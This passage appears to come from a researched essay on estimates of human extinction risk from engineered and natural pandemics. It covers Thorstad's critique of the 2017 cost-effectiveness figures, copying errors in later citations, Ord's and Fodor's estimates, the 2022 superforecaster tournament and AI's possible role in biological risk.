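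### Thorstad's objection

The undiscounted figures assume that if humanity avoids this one catastrophe, it will survive the whole million years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that other dangers would remain. This background risk shortens the future we can expect, which lowers the value of preventing the catastrophe.

If the total risk of extinction were 20% per century, with engineered disease contributing 2 percentage points, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, or 4 × 10¹² life-years, compared with the 10¹⁶ used in the 2017 paper. Cutting the biological risk by 1% would lower the total from 20% to 19.98%. If the cut were permanent, it would add about 5 billion life-years to the expected future, so at a cost of $250 billion, each life-year would cost $50.

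Thorstad then argues that present spending is unlikely to reduce risk in distant centuries. If only this century's risk falls, the gain is smaller:

0.0002 × 5 centuries × 10¹² life-years per century = 10⁹ life-years

The cost is now $250 per life-year, 2,000 times the original 12.5 cents. The five centuries are this one, assuming humanity survives it, and the four more it can then expect. Thorstad describes the spending in the 2017 paper as cutting biological risk in all periods, but the $250 billion buys only one century of protection, so $250 is the fairer comparison.

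| Estimate | 2017 paper | Total risk 1% a century | Total risk 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Model 2 | $31 to $1,600 | $3,000 to $150,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The Model 1 row corrects two errors in Thorstad's working paper. The paper gives the survey's lower figure as 0.005 instead of 0.0005, which makes the upper costs ten times too low. It also gives $13 for the 1% case, which would require a biological risk of 2%, more than the total risk of 1%.

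Thorstad's benchmark is the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that the best global health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars, or about $100 per life-year. Most of the revised costs are higher than that, but many would still look acceptable to health planners in a rich country. Under Models 1 and 3, reducing extinction risk is also still more cost-effective than reducing the paper's smaller biological threats. The objection most weakens the claim that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly better than any other use of money.

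The cost in Thorstad's one-century calculation depends only on the share of total risk that is biological. That share is a tenth if biological risk is 2% and total risk is 20%. If all of the risk were biological, the cost would be $25 whether the total risk was 1% or 20%. The Oxford survey's medians of 2% and 19% are not a reliable basis for estimating that share.

Economists treat background risk in much the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a constant yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as adding that percentage to the discount rate. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, which is why Thorstad's correction is milder than even the 1% discounting in the 2017 paper. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that a greater risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it.

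Thorstad also points out, in a footnote, that N and L are not independent, because riskier futures tend to be shorter. For example, there could be two equally likely worlds. In one, disease carries a 4% risk of extinction every century and humanity lasts 25 centuries on average. In the other, there is no such risk and humanity lasts 10,000 centuries. The average risk is 2% and the average future is about 5,000 centuries, so their product is about 100. But the product is 1 in the dangerous world and 0 in the safe one, so its true average is 0.5. Multiplying the averages overstates the benefit 200-fold, because it counts the safe world's long future as a benefit of a programme that does nothing there.

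The third of the paper's three mistakes concerns population. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, with low birth rates, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives come to 2.4 × 10¹² life-years. That change alone would raise Model 1's cost per life-year from 12.5 cents to about $520.

### Replies, 2023 to 2025

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in a forum discussion of the same title. He saw differences over modelling assumptions rather than mistakes. Ord thinks it is reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, but more contentious to assume that risk stays high. He adds that uncertainty about future risk raises the expected length of the future. The nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years, and a 1 in 400 chance of lasting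 that long would alone add 1.25 million years to that expected length, more than the 2017 paper's rounded figure. He also expects that including scenarios of permanent population decline would change the average little.

Ord was more interested in the footnote about N and L, and wished Thorstad had developed it. He also suggested a different objection: perhaps nobody should use averages like these to choose between policies, because much of their value comes from very unlikely, very long futures. Another participant asked why constant high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this the central point of disagreement.

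The journal *Ethics* published the article in October 2024 as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. Thorstad recalls in a forum comment that a referee found the submitted introduction too weak. That introduction claimed that the value of reducing existential risk would often be "far from astronomical". The revised claim is that under many assumptions "short-termist interventions will be more valuable", meaning those that help people in the near term. The following May, Mathers (2025) still asked whether anyone had a good reply, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

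Several writers have since developed Ord's point about uncertainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that some dangers are transitions that humanity has to survive only once, and gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough to make the expected stakes high, however credible the gloomier models are. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts for the sake of argument that background risk makes prevention 100 times less valuable, but replies that this hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people.

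How far this supports the 2017 figures depends on which risk estimate one accepts. Suppose there is some chance that risk falls to almost nothing after this century and stays there for a million years, and that otherwise it remains at 20% a century. With the survey's 2% risk estimate, a chance of about 1 in 1,300 would bring the cost down to $100 per life-year, and Chappell's 1% chance would bring it to about $12. To reach $100 with Model 3, the chance would have to be roughly 18% to 50%. With Model 2 it would have to be at least 31%, and at the low end of that model's range even certainty would not be enough. Defenders of the conservative models therefore have to show that lasting safety is fairly likely, or assume a future far larger than 10¹⁶ life-years, as Bentham's Bulldog does.

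Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to picking such probabilities without new evidence. The hopeful scenario requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low throughout the next million years or more. Thorstad doubts that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, since the total probability must be divided among countless other scenarios for the far future. Each further appeal to a small chance also reduces the expected value. Chappell replied under the post that sceptics cannot simply treat their own starting beliefs as the default, and that he finds lasting safety plausible if humanity survives the next few centuries.

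Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but it applies equally to the assumption of a 20% risk in every century forever, which nobody has established either. With the survey's 2% estimate, the spending passes the $100 test unless the chance of lasting safety is well under one in a thousand, and so low a chance seems hard to justify. With the paper's own conservative models, Thorstad's argument is stronger.

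## How later writers used and revised the numbers

The dispute over spending depends on which estimate of the risk one accepts. Writers were using the survey's figures well before the 2017 paper appeared. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote a report on twelve risks to civilisation for the Global Challenges Foundation. Rowe and Beard point out that its only source for the probability of unknown future risks was the Oxford survey. For synthetic biology, Pamlin and Armstrong gave their own estimate of a 0.01% chance within 100 years that civilisation collapses for good or everyone dies. This is 200 times lower than the survey's 2%, though it covers a broader outcome, and it also came from expert opinion. Beard and colleagues criticise the report for not having a transparent method for reaching its probabilities.

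By 2020, at least three articles by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, had referred to the survey. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Besiroglu asked whether a global biological catastrophe would cut the human population by 95% or more. An AI-generated abstract of the question lists the survey's 0.05% and 2% next to the 2017 paper's power-law figure for terrorism, but omits all the warnings that came with those figures.

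The abstract also misstates the power-law figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the yearly risk of extinction from terrorism at 1.4 in a million, which already includes a 10% chance that an attack killing 5 billion people leads to extinction. The abstract gives 1.4 in a million as the risk of the attack itself and treats the 10% as a further factor to apply, so a reader who multiplies the two gets an extinction risk ten times too low.

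Metaculus users were less pessimistic than the Oxford respondents. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) shows a forecast of 7% on Besiroglu's question, and a 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people alive. Dividing the survey's medians, a rough method, implies a one in five chance of complete extinction once an engineered pandemic had killed a billion people. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the forecast for a biotechnology catastrophe fell from 2.21% in June 2022 to 1.52% in September 2023. Taking 7% of 1.52% gives roughly a 0.1% chance that biotechnology kills at least 95% of people. That is about a twentieth of the survey's figure for extinction, but the calculation is crude because different people made the two forecasts at different times.

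### The survey as an anchor

Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA in April 2020, bet that most readers of his post had seen extinction estimates from the Oxford survey. He thought the numbers might have influenced their major decisions, and believed they had contributed to his own career change. He worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number people have already seen, even if it deserves little trust. He also worried about information cascades, in which each person relies on what earlier people said, until a common view rests on very little independent evidence.

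Aird did not try to count the people affected, and the only case he describes is his own career. But a forum post can inform policy advice directly. In 2021 Risto Uuk commented under the post that the database had led him to sources he had not seen. He was preparing a report on existential risks for a think tank at the Estonian parliament. The report was to give probabilities for several risks, including engineered pandemics.

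To counter anchoring, Aird collected every estimate he could find, so that readers would be influenced by differing figures. He also offered a blank spreadsheet where people could write down their own guesses before looking at anyone else's. Agreement among the estimates is weak evidence because, as Aird (2020) acknowledges in the database, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures and discussed them at length.

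The version of the database dated 20 May 2020 includes subjective quality weights for estimates of total risk. The survey has a weight of 10, Metaculus has 3, and each individual author who was given a weight has 1. Weighting the survey ten times as heavily as a single author seems too generous, because people answering a questionnaire at a conference probably did not judge independently or think about the question as hard as someone writing a book on it.

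Beard and colleagues made a similar complaint about the whole field in the same year. They found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed. They blamed this partly on researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes a writer look less credible and setting out the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

### Errors in copying

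Some of the figures changed as people copied them. Aird's database lists the 2017 paper's annual risk of existential catastrophe from a global pandemic as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The lower number is Model 2's minimum for a year, but the upper one is its maximum for a century; the maximum for a year is 8 × 10⁻⁷. Converting the database's range to a century gives a maximum of 0.8%, which makes the survey's 2% appear 2.5 times as high as the paper's maximum when it is actually 250 times as high.

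Aird also guesses that the range concerns natural pandemics, because a separate row covers biological warfare and terrorism, though he says it might include accidental releases. Model 2 covers only laboratory research. Aird marks the 2017 paper in the database as a source he had not properly read, and he took many entries from the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox's article.

The error may have begun in that appendix. The earlier version in Rowe and Beard has the correct range, so the slip happened later. But that version's summary sentence already describes the result as the probability of an existential risk "arising from a global pandemic", without mentioning laboratories, which could explain Aird's guess. The published article counts the 2017 paper as two sources, and the database has two matching rows. This is equally consistent with an error in the published appendix and a slip by Aird.

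Rowe and Beard also tried to trace Model 2's starting figure for laboratory accidents, but found no explicit reference to it in Gryphon's report. Someone may therefore have calculated the figure from Gryphon's results.

Several other figures changed on the way:

| Original | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rees: even odds that civilisation survives the century | Millett and Snyder-Beattie: about a 50% chance of extinction | A different outcome |
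| Pamlin and Armstrong: 0.01% for synthetic biology | Aird: 0.0001% | 100 times lower |
| Oxford survey: 0.0005 for a natural pandemic | Thorstad's working paper: 0.005 | 10 times higher |

The 0.0001% in the second row is Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for pandemics in general, so somebody probably copied the wrong line. The change to Rees's odds has spread furthest. Beard and colleagues also list Rees among writers who considered the probability of extinction. Aird's database preserves Rees's wording, but the May 2020 version includes his figure in an average of eight estimates of total risk. That average is 18.2% a century, or 13.5% without Rees's figure.

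### Ord, Fodor and Thorstad

Aird predicted that people would next anchor on the estimates in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, perhaps for another dozen years. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He asked readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, and said he meant them to show "the right order of magnitude".

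Ord's estimate of one in 30 is about 3.3%, not far above the survey's 2%, and some of the difference could be because Ord also counted permanent collapse. The estimates might be close because Ord and the Oxford respondents weighed similar reasons, or because of the anchoring that Aird feared, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

James Fodor replied to Ord in the same year with an estimate of 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, for extinction from engineered pandemics over the same period. That is nearly 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure, but Fodor left out permanent collapse, so they disagree by less than the ratio suggests. Fodor's estimate is close to the bottom of Model 2's range for a century, 0.00016%. He wrote that his numbers "should not be taken very seriously" and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord and why. In the comments, Will Bradshaw disputed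 some of Fodor's inputs.

In Part 13 of his series, published in December 2023, Thorstad searched Ord's chapter for an argument that leads to the 1 in 30 estimate and found none. He began with natural pandemics, where Ord's evidence points to a low risk, since past plagues did not destroy civilisation and the fossil record rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1% a century. Ord concludes that most of the remaining risk comes from permanent collapse, but Thorstad objected that Ord gives no reason to put the risk of such a collapse at 1 in 10,000.

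Ord argues that past laboratory escapes show that even the highest level of biosecurity is inadequate for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 flu. Thorstad answers that nobody gives a pandemic of that size a 1 in 30 chance of permanently ending civilisation. Ord also suggests that states might build a disease that could threaten all of humanity to use as a deterrent. Thorstad questions why they would, since nuclear weapons already deter and are easier to aim.

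Ord's sentence about deterrence closely follows one in the 2017 paper. Like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he first concedes that there is no evidence of any such attempt, then says that "the logic of deterrence" and mutually assured destruction could change that. He also uses their example of Aum Shinrikyo. The qualitative case in 2020 was therefore much the same as in 2017, but Ord's estimate was over 100 times the total of the 2017 paper's conservative models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had deliberately excluded future technology from those models, but Ord included it. Most of the increase thus depends on a judgement about how dangerous biotechnology will become, which Thorstad considers the least developed part of the chapter. He writes that, at the crucial point, Ord asks what will happen when more people can create a pandemic but does not answer.

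Commenters on the post objected to some of Thorstad's arguments. He had written that nobody believes 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. One commenter, Steven, replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect. Another agreed, but took Thorstad's point to be that Ord had not done this exercise either. To get evidence about the future, he suggested checking whether laboratory accidents have become more common as DNA sequencing has become cheaper, and extending the trend. He expected risk to rise, but said the net effect is not obvious because vaccines and protective equipment will also improve. He still called Ord's figure "ad hoc and opaque".

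Steven's correction is right and weakens the COVID-19 example, but it does not supply the missing argument for 1 in 30. Ord claims only to have found the right order of magnitude, but this does not defend his estimate, because he, Fodor and the 2017 paper disagree about the order of magnitude. Thorstad's very low starting point, one in ten billion or less for most events, also needs defending, because it is less obviously right for a technology that people could use to design deadlier diseases.

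### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They forecast alone and in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for good written reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the others' forecasts and were scored on accuracy.

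The figure for engineered disease came from a separate survey after the main tournament, which most participants answered. The institute left biological risks out of the tournament because its funders were concerned about information hazards, meaning information that could help someone do harm, according to a summary it wrote with Rose Hadshar. Because participants were asked about these risks only once, the result resembles the 2008 questionnaire more than a forecasting tournament, though it had many more respondents, and they had just spent months thinking about catastrophes.

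The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01%. The institute counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Engineered | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Models 2 and 3 | Extinction; Model 2 adds permanent collapse | A century | 0.00016% to 0.014% | – |
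| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction | A century | 0.0002% | – |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The superforecasters' 0.01% is 200 times lower than the survey's 2%. They also gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, whereas the Oxford respondents gave a 10% chance of at least a billion deaths. A tenth of humanity in 2022 was about 800 million people, so the thresholds are close, and the superforecasters thought a disaster of that size about 12 times less likely. Dividing the medians gives a 1 in 80 chance that such a disaster ends in extinction, compared with the survey's 1 in 5. Dividing medians is only a rough method, but the two groups seem to have disagreed by similar factors about how likely such a disaster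 is and how likely it is to end in extinction.

The superforecasters also thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity (1% against 0.8%). They thought engineered disease more likely to cause extinction, but only by a factor of about six, compared with 40 in the survey and more than 300 in Ord's book. With a ratio of six, a tenfold error in either figure could reverse the ranking of engineered above natural disease, which had been the survey's most robust result.

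The superforecasters' median falls inside the range of the 2017 models but does not confirm them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions about the near future, and Beard and colleagues note that their accuracy drops considerably for events more than a year away. A different group might also have given a different answer, as happened with extinction from AI, where the tournament's experts had a median of 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

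Hadshar and the institute compare their AI results with several earlier estimates, including the survey's 5%, but they compare the figure for engineered pathogens only with Ord's 3.3%. Their summary is careful but contains copying errors. It lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005%, but Aird's database has 0.05%. Written as a decimal, 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone probably added a percent sign without converting the number. The summary also puts the number of participating superforecasters at 80, although 88 answered the questions on AI.

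### AI and the older figures

By 2025 Ord's figure had taken the place that Aird predicted. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that "robust likelihoods are not possible" for biological agents. He reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low" but do not rule it out, while Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30. He gives neither the survey's 2% nor the 2017 paper's numbers.

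The contrast is a little misleading. Ord's figure includes permanent collapse, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh's sentence is about full extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also use "extremely low" in the same passage where they warn that uncertainty is no cause for reassurance.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes dangers that the 2017 models do not cover. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. They feared such bacteria would get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Past wars, terrorist attacks and accidents with modified influenza provide little evidence of how likely that is.

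In the review, ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three ways in which AI might lead to a global catastrophe, one of which is by advancing sciences such as biology faster than people can understand or govern them. He gives no number for this risk and does not adjust the 2008 or 2017 figures for AI uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives someone trying to do harm.

The tournament's participants discussed AI and disease together under the heading of AI. Many forecasters on one team mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI system might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. Sceptics on another team answered that making a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that even a very capable designer might need the cooperation of the people it meant to attack. Others pointed out that humanity would survive if even one isolated tribe did. Some also noted that AI could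 make countermeasures easier, although antidotes and vaccines would still take time to produce.

This makes the 0.01% for engineered pathogens hard to use as a measure of AI-assisted biology. A forecaster could have counted a disease designed by an AI system, or an attack by a terrorist with an AI assistant, under AI, under engineered pathogens or under both. The overlap could matter because the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 38 times their median for engineered pathogens. If disease were the means of killing in one in 38 of those AI scenarios, it would add as much risk as the whole 0.01%. The AI figure also depended on how fast the technology advances. Among superforecasters who answered the later survey, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070.
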